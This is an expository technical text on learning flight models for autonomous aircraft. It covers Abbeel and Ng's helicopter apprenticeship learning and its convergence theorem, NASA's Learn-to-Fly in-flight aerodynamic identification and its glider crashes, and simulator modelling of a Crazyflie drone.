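Dividing the limit by the maximum total, HRmax, leaves Hε + η, so the limit on the relative error grows linearly with the length of the flight. With the same ε and η, it reaches 27% after ten seconds. After about 39 seconds it reaches 100%, and the lemma no longer rules out any possible error. A longer flight therefore needs a more accurate model.

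The lemma does not require the model to be accurate everywhere, because a state that the policy almost never visits hardly affects the limit, however badly the model predicts what happens there. A demonstration can therefore replace exploration, because the pilot's flights supply data in the states that the pilot's way of flying reaches.

### Why the loop ends

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the model always gives an accurate estimate of how well the pilot's policy performs. After enough demonstrations, the program has good data on every state and action common in the pilot's flights, so the Simulation Lemma limits the error in the estimate. Showing that the estimate stays accurate is harder, because the program later adds data from its own failed flights and fits the same coefficients to all the data.

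For the linear model, Abbeel and Ng assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the later data. On the pilot's data, the true coefficients fit better than any clearly wrong set, by a margin that grows with the number of demonstrations. For a given wrong set, the probability that later data ever erases a margin of size a is at most e^(−a/σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. So with enough demonstrations, later data is very unlikely to make the model inaccurate on the pilot's flights.

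The second step shows that the program can enter poorly modelled states only a limited number of times. Each visit adds data about that state and the action taken, and after enough visits the model predicts the outcome well.

To see how the two steps combine, suppose the pilot earns 80 points in the air and the model rates the pilot's policy at 79. The program picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, and the pilot's policy is one of the options, so its choice is rated at least 79. If that policy then earns only 60 points in the air, the model overrated it by at least 19. With the ε and H used above, errors inside the well-modelled set account for at most 5 of those points. The other 14 must come from flights that left the set, so at least 14% of flights under this policy leave it. Those flights add data where the model was wrong. This can happen only a limited number of times,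 so the program must eventually find a policy about as good as the pilot's.

The theorem defines "about as good" using a tolerance α and a failure probability δ, both chosen by the designer. If the pilot gives enough demonstrations and the program tests each policy often enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loop ends with a policy that earns at most α less reward than the pilot. The number of rounds grows only polynomially with 1/α, 1/δ, H, Rmax and the size of the problem. In the linear case, that size depends on the number of state variables and control inputs and on how large the coefficients are, not on the number of separate states.

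The theorem's numbers are still far too large for planning a flight programme. For a discrete system with only ten states and two actions, with H = 100, Rmax = 1, α = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ demonstrations. That many are sufficient but not necessary, and Abbeel, Coates and colleagues needed at most three rounds in their flights.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits the number of unsatisfactory trials but not the number of crashes, and any unsatisfactory trial may end in a crash. In the theorem, a crash only means lost reward. For example, a policy might fly perfectly 93 times out of 100 and crash at the first step the other seven times. If a perfect flight earns 100 points, this policy loses only 7 points on average, so a tolerance of α = 7 would count it as equal to a flawless pilot. With a $70,000 helicopter, its crashes would cost an average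 of $4,900 per flight.

A larger penalty for crashing makes such a policy look worse, but it also widens the range of possible rewards, Rmax. The bound in the Simulation Lemma grows in proportion to Rmax. In the discrete formula, the number of demonstrations grows with the cube of Rmax for a fixed tolerance.

The proof also shows how a policy chosen only to fly well can be unsafe. Whenever the loop has to continue, the model has overestimated the reward of the policy that the helicopter just flew. A search for the highest predicted reward tends to favour policies whose predicted reward is inflated by the model's errors, and these can take the helicopter into poorly modelled states, just as an exploration policy would.

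Abbeel and Ng answer from experience that exploitation policies "tend to be more benign" in practice, and that none of the many dozens they had flown had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth. This is useful evidence, but it comes from designs that already discouraged violent control. Ng and colleagues, for example, used a reward that penalised large control inputs and abrupt movements. A more flexible model with a less careful reward might produce rougher policies.

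The reward can make an exploitation policy dangerous even when the model is good. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a reward that weighted 24 quantities, such as position error and the change in each control input. They tried an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the resulting policy flies like the pilot. The intermediate weights often produced policies that were unsafe to fly, so the team instead adjusted by hand the weights for the quantities that differed most from the pilot's flight.

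The first crash in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter work happened while a human pilot was manually exploring the boundaries of the flight envelope. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, which strained the rotor head, the assembly that holds the blades, so much that it disintegrated in mid-air. Abbeel and Ng mention the crash to show how dangerous aggressive exploration is, and the danger remains when a person does the exploring. A fitted model needs data from varied control inputs, and somebody has to make those inputs on a real aircraft.

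The demonstrations must also cover the task, but they need not be skilful. The proof requires only that the first model be accurate for at least one good policy, so a few good flights among many bad ones are enough. Even bad flights are enough if they pass through the states that a good policy would use. If no demonstration reaches those states, the proof no longer guarantees that the program will find a good policy.

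The theorem also assumes that some setting of the coefficients describes the true dynamics. Abbeel and colleagues admitted in 2010 that this was "highly unlikely to hold true" for their helicopters, although the procedure worked very well. If the assumption fails, the protection against later data weakens, because one set of coefficients may not fit both the pilot's flights and the program's failures. The blog post raises the related concern that the loop computes an approximate policy from an approximate model, when learning methods generally do better to avoid approximating twice.

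### Hovering and competition manoeuvres

Researchers flew helicopters using models learned from flight data before the theorem existed. In 2001 Bagnell and Schneider achieved a sustained hover with a policy that, according to Ng and colleagues, operated only the cyclic. They had optimised it over many plausible models. A short recording fits many models, and a policy that suits only the best-fitting one may fail on the real aircraft. Suppose a bold policy scores 95 on four of five plausible models but crashes at once on the fifth and scores 0, while a cautious policy scores 85 on all five. The bold policy averages 76, so a search over all five models picks the cautious one. Randomly varying a simulator's physics during training relies on the same idea.

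The amount of pilot data behind the later flights was small:

| Flights | Recorded pilot data | What the helicopter flew |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues, 2003 | 339 seconds to fit the model, 140 to test it | Hover and three competition manoeuvres |
| Abbeel and colleagues, 2006 | 5 minutes of control sweeps, plus the pilot's funnels for the funnel flights | Flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel |
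| Abbeel and colleagues, 2010 | 20 minutes, plus about 10 demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow | Two airshows, with flips, rolls, loops and tic-tocs |
| Abbeel and colleagues, autorotation | 10 minutes of autorotations and 10 minutes of powered sweeps for each control | 25 unpowered landings |

An earlier team had designed a controller that flew the same Yamaha R-50 successfully in simulation but not in the air, so Ng and colleagues tested their model on the 140 seconds of data they had kept out of the fitting. They used it to predict the helicopter's motion over various lengths of time and checked that the true state rarely fell outside the model's error bars.

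Ng and colleagues then had the program search for a policy in the simulator. The policy was a small neural network whose connections they chose by hand, based on which control should correct which error. Random disturbances made every simulated flight different, so the same policy scored differently each time, and a search using these scores never found a reasonable controller. They solved this by drawing the random numbers once and reusing them for every policy. The score then changed only when the policy changed, and ordinary hill-climbing worked. Each score came from 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds.

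The learned policy kept the helicopter stable on its first real flight, and it hovered more steadily than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha to fly the R-50. Ng and colleagues then chose the first three manoeuvres from the hardest class of an American competition for model helicopters. The helicopter flies backwards around a triangle, turning on the spot along the way, in one manoeuvre, circles with its nose towards the centre in another, and flies a vertical rectangle in the third.

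The helicopter follows a path by chasing a target point that moves along it, and it always lags a little behind the point. Penalising this lag would have encouraged risky, aggressive flying to remove an error that didn't matter. Ng and colleagues instead penalised the helicopter's distance from the path and separately rewarded progress along it.

In 2004 Ng's group also achieved a sustained inverted hover. To hold up an upside-down helicopter, the rotor blades have to push air towards its top, the reverse of normal flight.

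### Flips from upright data

Stanford flew the flips, rolls and funnels with an XCell Tempest helicopter, about 1.4 metres long and weighing roughly 6 kilograms. For the flips and rolls, the pilot performed frequency sweeps, moving each control back and forth at varying rates to reveal how the helicopter responds. All the data came from upright flight because the sensors were less accurate upside down, but the first model was still accurate enough for both manoeuvres.

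The pilot's demonstrations included no inverted flight, so the flips went beyond the coverage that the theorem assumes. The model could still predict inverted flight from upright data because its equations describe forces along axes fixed to the helicopter's body. Measured along those axes, and with gravity subtracted, the forces do not depend on which way up the helicopter is. Someone who didn't know this would have had to record inverted flights or have the program collect the data by flying inverted itself.

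The first flip controller could flip indefinitely in the simulator, but it oscillated in the air. The pilot's flips did not oscillate, so the team increased the penalty for changing the control inputs between steps. The resulting controller was the final one.

In a tail-in funnel, the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail towards the centre, pitched back so that the main rotor's thrust also pulls it inwards. At a radius r of 5 metres and a speed v of 5.3 metres a second, the pitch angle is arctan(v²/(rg)), or about 30 degrees. The first controllers did not fly funnels well, and the team went through two more rounds of the loop. Controllers without a correction for accumulated heading error drifted 20 to 40 degrees off heading. Their linear approximation of the dynamics around the planned flight became so inaccurate at those angles that the controllers often failed completely.

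The final tail-in controller flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. According to Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, expert pilots can keep up this accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

### Combining imperfect demonstrations

The same form of model was less accurate in more aggressive manoeuvres, where its predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes wrong by as much as 3 g. Abbeel and colleagues attributed this mainly to the model leaving out the air that the helicopter stirs up, which changes how the helicopter responds. The model tracked only the helicopter's own motion and the speed of its main rotor.

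In the 2010 work, they therefore built a separate, more accurate model for each manoeuvre. The pilot flew the manoeuvre about ten times, and the team typically kept the best five. No single demonstration was perfect, and averaging them moment by moment would not have helped. If one flip ran slightly ahead of another, the average could combine an upright helicopter with an inverted one and produce a flight path no helicopter could follow.

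Their algorithm treats every demonstration as a noisy, time-stretched copy of the flight the pilot intended. It estimates the intended flight, matches each demonstration to it moment by moment, and repeats both steps until the estimate and the matches stop changing. The team could also add advice like that given to a novice pilot, such as keeping a flip in one place or a loop in a vertical plane.

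Once the demonstrations were aligned, the program could fit a correction for each moment of the manoeuvre, using data from within a second or two of that moment. These corrections capture the effects of the moving air without an equation for the air itself. They apply only near the path the pilot demonstrated, so a different manoeuvre needs its own demonstrations. For longer missions, Abbeel and colleagues suggested learning a library of short manoeuvres that a planner could combine in sequence.

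In flight, the controller predicted the next two seconds and recomputed its plan 20 times a second. This is model predictive control, which the Crazyflie's planner also used in a simpler form. During a tic-toc in a 20-mile-an-hour wind, a gust pushed the helicopter so far off course that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. The controller recovered, which would not have been possible with a plan fixed before take-off. A safety pilot stood by with a transmitter, and the computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the pilot held down a switch.

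The tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail towards the ground, shows how much the demonstrations contributed. The team tried extensively to write a path for it by hand, but every attempt failed. The path the algorithm inferred from the pilot's flights worked the first time. Abbeel and colleagues do not report whether any of the failures damaged a helicopter.

The loop also kept improving flights that already worked. In one airshow, the typical position error fell from 3.29 metres in the first autonomous run to 1.75 metres after the program had added its own flight data to the model. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

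### Landing without an engine

A helicopter whose engine fails can still land by autorotation. As it descends, air flowing up through the rotor keeps the blades turning, and the pilot uses their stored energy to slow the final descent. If the rotor slows too much on the way down, the helicopter may be impossible to save.

This makes data collection dangerous, because the large control inputs that identify a model best also slow the rotor. The pilot therefore made only small, gentle inputs during autorotation and made the large ones in powered flight, where the engine held the rotor speed steady. Abbeel and colleagues wrote their equations so that most of the coefficients were the same in both conditions, which let them estimate those coefficients from the powered data. Only the equation for rotor speed was specific to autorotation. They found it hard to model how the nearby ground affects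 the rotor, and large inputs close to the ground were too dangerous, so they estimated a simple height correction from flight data.

The controller brought the helicopter down at 5 metres a second while flying it forward at 8. At 9 metres above the ground it began to flare, slowing the helicopter almost to a stop at half a metre, and then let it settle. The team based the flare on the pilot's best demonstration but slowed it down. The pilot could judge height better than the computer, so he preferred to arrive fast and convert the speed into rotor energy at the right moment. The computer could measure rotor speed better than the pilot, so a slower approach was safer for it.

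All 25 test landings were gentle and caused no damage. With a sample of 25, the true rate of damaging landings could still be as high as 11% (95% confidence).

The hardest manoeuvre, called chaos, went beyond what the pilot had demonstrated. The helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning around its vertical axis, here at 320 degrees a second. The program learned from the pilot's ordinary flips, and the team redesigned the controller to control only the tilt of the rotor, not the direction of the nose. The helicopter turned 16 degrees between commands, so the controller also had to correct for the change in direction while each command was in effect.

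Abbeel and colleagues give no formal guarantee that their controllers will cope with changes in the helicopter's mass, engine or surrounding air. They judged the system nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres, based on many successful flights and extensive simulation. Worn equipment or a shifted balance could still degrade its flying. If the changes were modest, refitting the model to new flight data could correct much of the error. Refitting took only seconds, so the team could run several test flights on one eight-minute tank of fuel.

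## Identifying the aerodynamics during the first flight

The Stanford team refitted its helicopter models between flights. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tried to fit its models in the air, so that an aeroplane's controller could improve during the flight. Engineers normally model a new aeroplane's aerodynamics from airflow calculations and wind-tunnel tests before its first flight. If the flight data are too sparse in some region, they fly again. Learn-to-Fly aimed to replace most of this work with measurements made in flight.

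Other researchers had already fitted models in flight so that a controller could adapt to damage, and one such controller flew on a modified F-16. According to *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly* by Snyder, Bacon and colleagues, these systems started with a great deal of information about the undamaged aircraft. A Learn-to-Fly controller has to keep an aeroplane in the air with little information about it at first.

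The project first tested the modelling on its own. *Learn-To-Fly Project Overview* (Brandon, 2014) describes flights in an Aermacchi Impala jet in which a pilot flew the manoeuvres while a computer in the rear cockpit fitted the model. Green and red lights showed whether the model was good enough. A poor model could not endanger the jet, because the pilot was flying it.

### Test inputs and measured forces

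Each cycle of the Learn-to-Fly program starts by moving all the control surfaces slightly at once. The program does this by adding a sum of sine waves to each surface's command. These signals are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over time, so the program can work out which surface caused which part of the motion. The aeroplane strays only slightly from its path because each signal also averages to zero and the designers time its waves so that their peaks don't coincide.

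These inputs show how the aeroplane behaves near one flight condition. The guidance software covers more conditions by slowly varying the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) and the sideslip (the angle at which it meets the nose from the side).

The program then works out the aerodynamic forces from the aeroplane's motion, because no sensor measures them directly. It converts each force into a coefficient. For the vertical force, the formula is

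C_Z = m·a_z/(q̄·S)

where m is the mass, a_z the accelerometer reading along the aeroplane's vertical axis, S the wing area and q̄ the dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the airspeed. Morelli, in *Real-Time Global Nonlinear Aerodynamic Modeling for Learn-To-Fly*, used the Bat-4, a 52-kilogram propeller aeroplane with a wingspan of 3.9 metres. In level flight at 50 knots near sea level, its weight of 514 newtons, divided by a dynamic pressure of 405 newtons per square metre and a wing area of 1.77 square metres, gives a coefficient of about 0.72. Doubling the speed at the same angle of attack would quadruple the force but leave the coefficient almost unchanged, so one model can use data from many speeds.

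The program calculates the moments, or turning effects, from the aeroplane's rotation. The pitching moment coefficient C_m is roughly I·q̇/(q̄·S·c̄), where I is the moment of inertia in pitch, q̇ the angular acceleration and c̄ the wing's average width from front to back. The gyroscopes measure rotation rates, so the program differentiates and smooths their readings to get q̇. The smoothing uses two later samples, which delays the result by 0.04 seconds at 50 samples a second.

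All of these formulas need the aeroplane's mass, moments of inertia and wing dimensions, which the engineers supplied before the flight.

### Fitting the coefficients

For each force and moment, the program fits the equation z = Xθ + ε. The column z holds the measured coefficient of that force or moment, with one row for each time sample. Each column of X holds the values of one candidate term, such as the angle of attack, the elevator deflection or the product of the two. The program chooses the numbers θ that minimize the sum of the squared errors ε.

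From about 45 seconds of flight, Morelli's program found this model for the Bat-4's pitching moment:

C_m = 0.004 − 0.151α − 1.015α² − 9.93(q·c̄/2V) − 0.599δ

Here α is the angle of attack and δ the elevator deflection, both in radians, q is the pitch rate and V the airspeed. The α terms have negative coefficients, so raising the nose creates a moment that lowers it again, which makes the aeroplane stable in pitch. The slope of C_m with respect to α is −0.33 at 5° and −0.51 at 10°, so the stability increases as the nose rises. Setting C_m and q to zero gives the elevator position that holds a steady angle of attack, which is 1.6° up for 5° and 5.1° up for 10°.

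A remote pilot imitated an aeroplane released from a height by slowing the Bat-4 with its nose high, letting the nose drop, and easing it up again. A model built from two of these manoeuvres predicted the forces and moments in the next two well, but the side force and rolling moment less accurately. A model built from one manoeuvre was slightly worse, and using more than two helped very little. When the engine changed speed without a command, the predicted fore-and-aft force became less accurate because the model had no term for that change.

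The Crazyflie's program refitted its neural network only after every ten flights. The Learn-to-Fly program processes each measurement as it arrives, and its model has few enough terms for an engineer to check by eye.

### A small matrix that holds the whole flight

The Learn-to-Fly program stores a small triangular matrix, one with zeros below its diagonal, instead of every measurement. Refitting the model to all the measurements would become slower as the flight went on. The rolling-moment model for the E1, the project's powered aeroplane, had 25 candidate terms. Its matrix needs 26 columns, one for each term and one for the measured coefficient, and holds at most 351 numbers. Ten minutes of raw data for those columns, at 50 samples a second, would be 780,000 numbers.

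A model with one term shows how this works. Suppose z = θx, and the only measurement so far is x = 3, z = 6. The matrix then has (3, 6) as its top row. The next measurement is x = 4, z = 9, and the program adds it underneath:

| | x | z |
|---|---|---|
| Stored row | 3 | 6 |
| New row | 4 | 9 |

It then combines the two rows so that the lower left number becomes zero. The new top row is 0.6 times the stored row plus 0.8 times the new one, or (5, 10.8). The new bottom row is −0.8 times the stored row plus 0.6 times the new one, or (0, 0.6). The multipliers are 0.6 = 3/5 and 0.8 = 4/5, where 5 = √(3² + 4²).

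The estimate of θ is now 10.8/5 = 2.16. Fitting both measurements directly gives (3·6 + 4·9)/(3² + 4²) = 54/25, which is also 2.16. The 0.6 in the bottom row is the square root of the sum of squared errors. The program can discard both measurements because the matrix contains all the information needed for the fit. With 25 terms, it does the same calculation one column at a time, 50 times a second.

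The program can easily drop a term from the matrix, but adding one would require all the earlier data. The engineers therefore have to choose the candidate terms before take-off. The computing power on board limits how many terms they can include.

The fit also weights all the data equally, so it is influenced most by the speeds at which the aeroplane spends most of its time, and the model can be poor at speeds at which it rarely flies. If a wing were damaged halfway through a flight, measurements from before the damage would continue to pull the estimates towards the old values. Earlier work on damaged aircraft dealt with this by fitting only recent data.

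### Choosing terms and setting gains

The program decides five times a second which candidate terms belong in the model. Including every term would let the model fit noise as well as aerodynamics. Because the terms overlap, the program first removes the part of each term that earlier terms already explain. It then keeps the term only if the remainder reduces the sum of squared errors by more than a cautious estimate of the noise.

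Morelli's program treated everything faster than about 2 cycles a second as noise. It added a term to the model only if the term lowered the sum of squared errors by more than the noise variance, multiplied by 25 to be safe. If the measured variance were 0.0004, for example, the term would have to lower the sum by more than 0.01. Each term also had to explain at least 0.5% of the variation in the data.

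The controller then uses the model to choose its gains, which determine how strongly it responds to an error. The main design, a nonlinear dynamic inversion controller, calculates the moment needed to produce the desired rotation, uses the model to estimate the moment the air already exerts, and commands the control surfaces to supply the difference.

The pitch gains are K_q = 2ζω, which acts on errors in pitch rate, and K_α = ω/(2ζ), which acts on errors in angle of attack. The designers set the damping ratio ζ to 0.8 for a smooth response. They set ω to the aeroplane's natural pitch frequency, √|q̄·S·c̄·C_mα/I|, where C_mα is the slope of the pitching moment with respect to angle of attack, so that the controller would neither speed up nor slow down the natural oscillation. With the Bat-4's numbers at 5° and 50 knots, ω is about 3 radians a second, so K_q would be 4.8 and K_α 1.9.

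The last step divides the commanded moment among the control surfaces. The team first tried minimising the sum of the deflections, but this was unstable. If two ailerons are equally effective, tiny errors in the estimates make one look slightly stronger, and the method assigns it the whole command. At the next update the other may look stronger, and the whole command switches to it. The team chose to minimise the sum of their squares instead, which splits the command 50.5% to 49.5% if the estimates are 1.01 and 0.99.

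### Why good control makes learning harder

A good controller damps the aeroplane's response to test inputs, as it does for any other disturbance. The less the aeroplane moves, the less the program can learn about its aerodynamics. Snyder and colleagues describe control and learning as being at odds.

Their controller had an adaptive part that estimated any moment missing from the model, passed the estimate through a filter that lets slow changes through and holds back fast ones, and cancelled the result. If the filter's rate is K and a test input oscillates at w radians a second, the fraction of the input's effect that survives is w/√(w² + K²). With K at 10 per second, an input at 2 cycles a second keeps 78% of its effect, but one at half a cycle a second keeps only 30%. With the same sensor noise, the program would need about 11 times as much data to estimate a coefficient equally well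 from the slower input as it would if the controller cancelled none of that input's effect.

Feedback also makes the effects of the angle of attack and the elevator hard to tell apart. Suppose the true pitching moment is z = 0.2α − 0.6δ, where α is the angle of attack and δ is the elevator deflection. This describes an unstable aeroplane with a working elevator. If the controller always sets δ equal to α, every measurement satisfies z = −0.4α. A stable aeroplane whose elevator did nothing would produce the same data. Only an elevator movement that doesn't follow the angle of attack can distinguish the two, so the controller must not suppress all the test inputs.

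The team had this kind of trouble with Woodstock, an unpowered glider with joined wings, eight control surfaces spread across them, two more at the tips and a moving tail. One group developed the modelling software using a simple controller, while another developed the adaptive controller using perfect coefficients from the simulator. Each part worked well in simulation on its own, but when both ran together, one or more surfaces began to buzz intermittently at high frequency.

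The team smoothed the simulator's aerodynamic tables, which made no difference, and used filtering to rule out sensor noise. It then compared the learned coefficients with the simulator's true ones. The estimated effects of the tip surfaces and the tail were wrong by 30%, and in some cases by 50%. If the estimate of a surface's effect is 50% too low, the controller moves that surface twice as far as it should.

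Snyder and colleagues first blamed the suppressed test inputs and made the controller less aggressive, but the buzz continued. They also built a simpler controller, Generalized Pilot, which mostly corrected attitude errors as a remote pilot would and made little use of the angle of attack. It did not buzz, but the errors in surface effectiveness were still 30% during manoeuvres.

Changing the list of candidate terms finally fixed the problem for both controllers. The team removed a term with the cube of the angle of attack, which gave bad predictions beyond the range of the data because the error from a wrong cubic term grows eightfold when the angle doubles. They added the square of the sideslip to describe effects that are the same for left and right sideslip, which a term that changes sign with sideslip can't do. They also added products of the angle of attack and some surface deflections,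 so that a surface's effectiveness could vary with the angle of attack.

The fix suggests that a missing term did more harm in this case than the conflict between control and learning. The conflict also mattered, because the simpler controller distorted the test inputs less and gave more accurate models. Engineers found the error only because the simulator contained the true coefficients, which are not available on an aircraft's first flight.

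### The powered aeroplane

The project flew its aircraft for about two and a half weeks at Fort A.P. Hill, an army base in Virginia. *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations* lists one powered aeroplane and four gliders, two of them with unconventional shapes. Snyder and colleagues report 13 test flights in their text, but their table describes ten, of which the powered E1 flew eight and Woodstock gliders flew two.

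The E1 was a radio-controlled racing aeroplane built from a kit. A pilot on the ground handled takeoff and landing on every flight, and could switch back to direct control at any time. This made it much safer to test learning on the E1 than on an aircraft that depended on the program from the start.

In Flights 2 and 3, the program learned while the pilot flew laps at different speeds. The pilot then handed over, and the controller followed waypoints without any noticeable jolt. In Flight 3 the pilot also brought the aeroplane close to a stall, where the wing loses lift because the angle of attack is too high. The controller took over and recovered.

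The controller included its adaptive part in Flight 3 but not in Flight 2. The aircraft tracked roll and yaw better in Flight 3, but pitch worse. Snyder and colleagues draw no conclusion from the comparison because each controller had a different learned model. The models had no terms for thrust, although the E1's motor was strong for its weight. When the nose is high, part of the thrust pushes upwards, and the program counted that part as lift.

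Flight 4 was the only flight of the Generalized Pilot controller, and it ended in a roll oscillation. The modelling software updated its results only while the test inputs were running, and the team had switched those inputs off for this test, so the controller kept its last gains. At half speed a surface produces a quarter of the moment and the air damps a roll half as strongly, so the controller needs much larger gains. The roll gain was 0.06 when the pilot handed over at the target speed of 55 knots, but 0.5 when he later handed over at half that speed. The automatic throttle then accelerated the aeroplane to 55 knots, where the gain was about eight times too large. The roll oscillation grew until the pilot took back control.

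The fault occurred because the controller did not recalculate the effect of the learned coefficients for the current airspeed, which the aeroplane was measuring throughout. The coefficients themselves hardly depend on speed, so they did not cause the fault. It still shows that a model that is correct at one moment can produce a dangerous controller a few seconds later.

In Flights 5 and 6, the program learned while the adaptive controller was flying, and the estimated roll coefficients were in much the same range as in flights under pilot control. The largest drift was in Flight 3, under pilot control, when the estimated roll damping fell by 30%. A fall of that size makes the aeroplane's roll response about 1.4 times slower, not 3.33 times slower as Snyder and colleagues say.

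### Learning to fly an unstable aeroplane

To test the program on an unstable aeroplane, the team destabilised the E1 in flight with a feedback loop that moved the left elevator in response to the angle of attack. The modelling software could not measure the left elevator, and the controller could not command it.

Engineers express pitch stability as the static margin, the distance by which the centre of gravity lies ahead of the position that would make the aeroplane neutrally stable, as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width. When the margin is negative, a small nose-up error grows. For Flight 11, *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly* gives about −20% in its table but −16.4% in its text. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan later used −16.4% throughout *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* for the same test, so that figure is probably correct.

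| Flight | What the team changed | Controller | Remote pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Pitch, static margin about −10% | Stabilised the aeroplane and flew to the waypoint | Coped with large stick inputs |
| 10 | Roll, to about neutral stability | Settled after a few roll oscillations | Large oscillations at first, then better control |
| 11 | Pitch, static margin −16.4% or −20% | Recovered after a couple of pitch oscillations | Barely in control with nearly full stick |

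In Flight 10 the team aimed for a roll error that doubled every 0.5 seconds, but the feedback was too weak to produce it. No flight therefore tested learning against an instability as fast as the earlier half-second example.

The magazine Aerospace America reported the organisers' claim that the software levelled the aeroplane moments after a remote pilot had failed to. As the magazine also reported, the researchers had not programmed the software with the aeroplane's own aerodynamic model. However, Snyder and colleagues did give the E1 an initial guess, taken from a completely different aircraft of similar size, and that guess described a stable aeroplane.

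For the first few seconds of Flight 11, the controller used a model with the wrong sign for the pitch stability derivative, C_mα. The nose swung a long way before the program had enough data to find that C_mα was positive. The gains then changed and the flight became smooth. Snyder and colleagues say the controller's robustness is critical during this period, because the learned model cannot help until the aeroplane has moved enough to reveal its behaviour.

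The adaptive part had to keep the aeroplane under control during those seconds. It uses L1 adaptive control, which is designed to react quickly to unknown disturbances without making the controls oscillate. At each step it predicts how the rotation rates should change if the aeroplane responds as desired, compares this with the gyroscope readings, and attributes the difference to a missing moment. A filter then passes the slower part of the correction to the control surfaces. In Flight 11 the corrections were large at first and became smaller once the model had improved, but they never fell to zero because the test inputs and the wind continued.

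Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan proved that, under several conditions, this design keeps the aeroplane's behaviour within a fixed distance of an ideal system's, and that this distance shrinks as the controller runs faster. One condition is a minimum time between changes to the desired response, which changes whenever the program updates its model. A rapid series of changes can make a system unstable even if each response is stable on its own.

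The flights did not meet all the conditions of the theorem, which assumes errors that the controls can cancel directly and that grow in proportion to the aeroplane's motion. Snyder and colleagues write that the wrong initial model probably caused errors of other kinds, and that tracking was worse than the theorem guarantees. The evidence that the aeroplane stays under control while it learns therefore comes from the flights, in which the controller took over the destabilised E1 at least six times and succeeded every time. With six successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39% (95% confidence).

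The E1 also had far more than an initial guess, so it did not learn from scratch by the definition used here. The engineers supplied the equations of motion, the mass, the inertia, the candidate terms and the structure of the controller, and a pilot flew it to a safe height in its stable configuration. Still, within seconds, the program identified the aerodynamics of an aeroplane that differed sharply from its starting model.

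### Two lost gliders

The Woodstock gliders had no engine or pilot to get them into steady flight. The team released them from a tethered helium balloon because this was cheap and allowed quick repeats. A sail kept the balloon pointing into the wind, and the glider hung with its nose away from the tether. Each flight began with almost no airspeed and an angle of attack well beyond 90°. Control surfaces have little effect at such low speeds, and engineers don't understand the aerodynamics at such angles well. Snyder and colleagues thought it very unlikely that they would have a good initial model.

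As the first glider was released, its controller commanded the nose up, which made the moving tail rise and hit the balloon's support structure. The impact stripped the arm that connects the tail to its motor. Without a working tail, the glider turned onto its back and spiralled to the ground. The failure was mechanical, though a controller that waited for the glider to clear the balloon might have prevented it. The learning program had no real chance to affect the outcome.

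The second glider cleared the balloon and began to raise its nose. The test range was small, so the guidance software soon commanded a turn. The glider stalled and began to spiral. Snyder and colleagues think the program had not yet learned to control it.

False readings from a faulty altimeter then switched the controller into its landing mode, which changes the pitch to follow a set glide path and assumes that the wing isn't stalled. A stalled aeroplane usually has to lower its nose before it can climb back to its path, but the controller held the nose up and kept the glider stalled. The spiral changed direction on the way down, and the glider never recovered. The sensor fault and the design of the landing mode made recovery less likely, but the glider had lost control before the altimeter failed.

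The gliders also had less time to learn than the E1. Starting from steady flight, the Bat-4 needed roughly 20 seconds of test inputs for a usable model. The second glider had to recover, learn and turn at the same time. Snyder and colleagues recommend that an aircraft avoid manoeuvres while it learns its dynamics, if the range is large enough, and that a supervising function determine when it has learned enough to navigate. They conclude that the method is feasible but does not yet work on every aircraft. Aerospace America (2018) reported several successful flights and a demonstration of feasibility, without mentioning either crash.

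### Work after the flights

The project later added thrust to the model by including terms for the propeller's speed relative to the airspeed. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan note that the team had not flown further tests to see how this affected the controllers.

*A Learn-to-Fly Approach for Adaptively Tuning Flight Control Systems* (Grauer, 2021) applies the same idea to the narrower task of adjusting an existing controller's gains, without any information about the aircraft's dynamics or the controller's internal structure. The pilot moves the stick for ten seconds, and the program fits a simple model of how the aircraft and controller respond together. It then changes each gain by 10%, repeats the test to measure the effect, and calculates better gains.

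Grauer tested this on a realistic simulation of a 7.4-kilogram aeroplane that included sensor noise. The aim was to slow the pitch response from 7.3 to 5.0 radians a second, which would make the aeroplane easier for a remote pilot to fly, and to reduce the damping ratio from 0.8 to 0.7. After five manoeuvres and 65 seconds of data, the program had reached 4.99 radians a second and a damping ratio of 0.69.

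The simulated aeroplane was stable to begin with, so the pilot could fly the first ten-second test without feedback. An unstable aircraft would need a working controller before that test. Grauer's calculation can also fail if the starting gains are too far from the best ones, and he suggests using a prior model to choose the starting gains.

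## Training in simulation before flying

In a simulator, a policy can crash without damaging a real aircraft and, unlike the second Woodstock glider, can take as long as it needs to learn. The real aircraft takes off only once the simulated one flies well. Most of the danger is then in the first real flights, because no aircraft behaves exactly like its simulation, a difference engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap.

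### From measurements to a first flight

Engineers usually measure the aircraft, build a simulator from the measurements, vary the quantities they are unsure of, train a policy, and copy it to the aircraft without further learning. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to a newer version of the drone that Lambert and colleagues flew. The new drone weighs 40 grams, or 44 with propeller guards, and its motors can lift about three times its weight.

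The simulator computes each rotor's thrust from its speed, adds gravity, and calculates how the drone moves and turns. It also models the time motors take to change speed, with each motor completing 63% of a commanded change after 50 milliseconds and 95% after 150.

The team measured the motor's speed during flight with an infrared sensor and a reflective strip under a propeller. They measured thrust on a stand built from a scale and a rotating arm. To find the moments of inertia, they made the drone spin in flight by sending its motors unequal commands for about half a second, and then a stabilising controller steadied it. They adjusted the inertia in the simulator until the simulated rotation matched the recorded one.

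That last measurement requires a controller that can already fly the drone, and it holds for only one configuration. For example, propeller guards add 10% to the mass but nearly double the yaw inertia, because they sit far from the centre.

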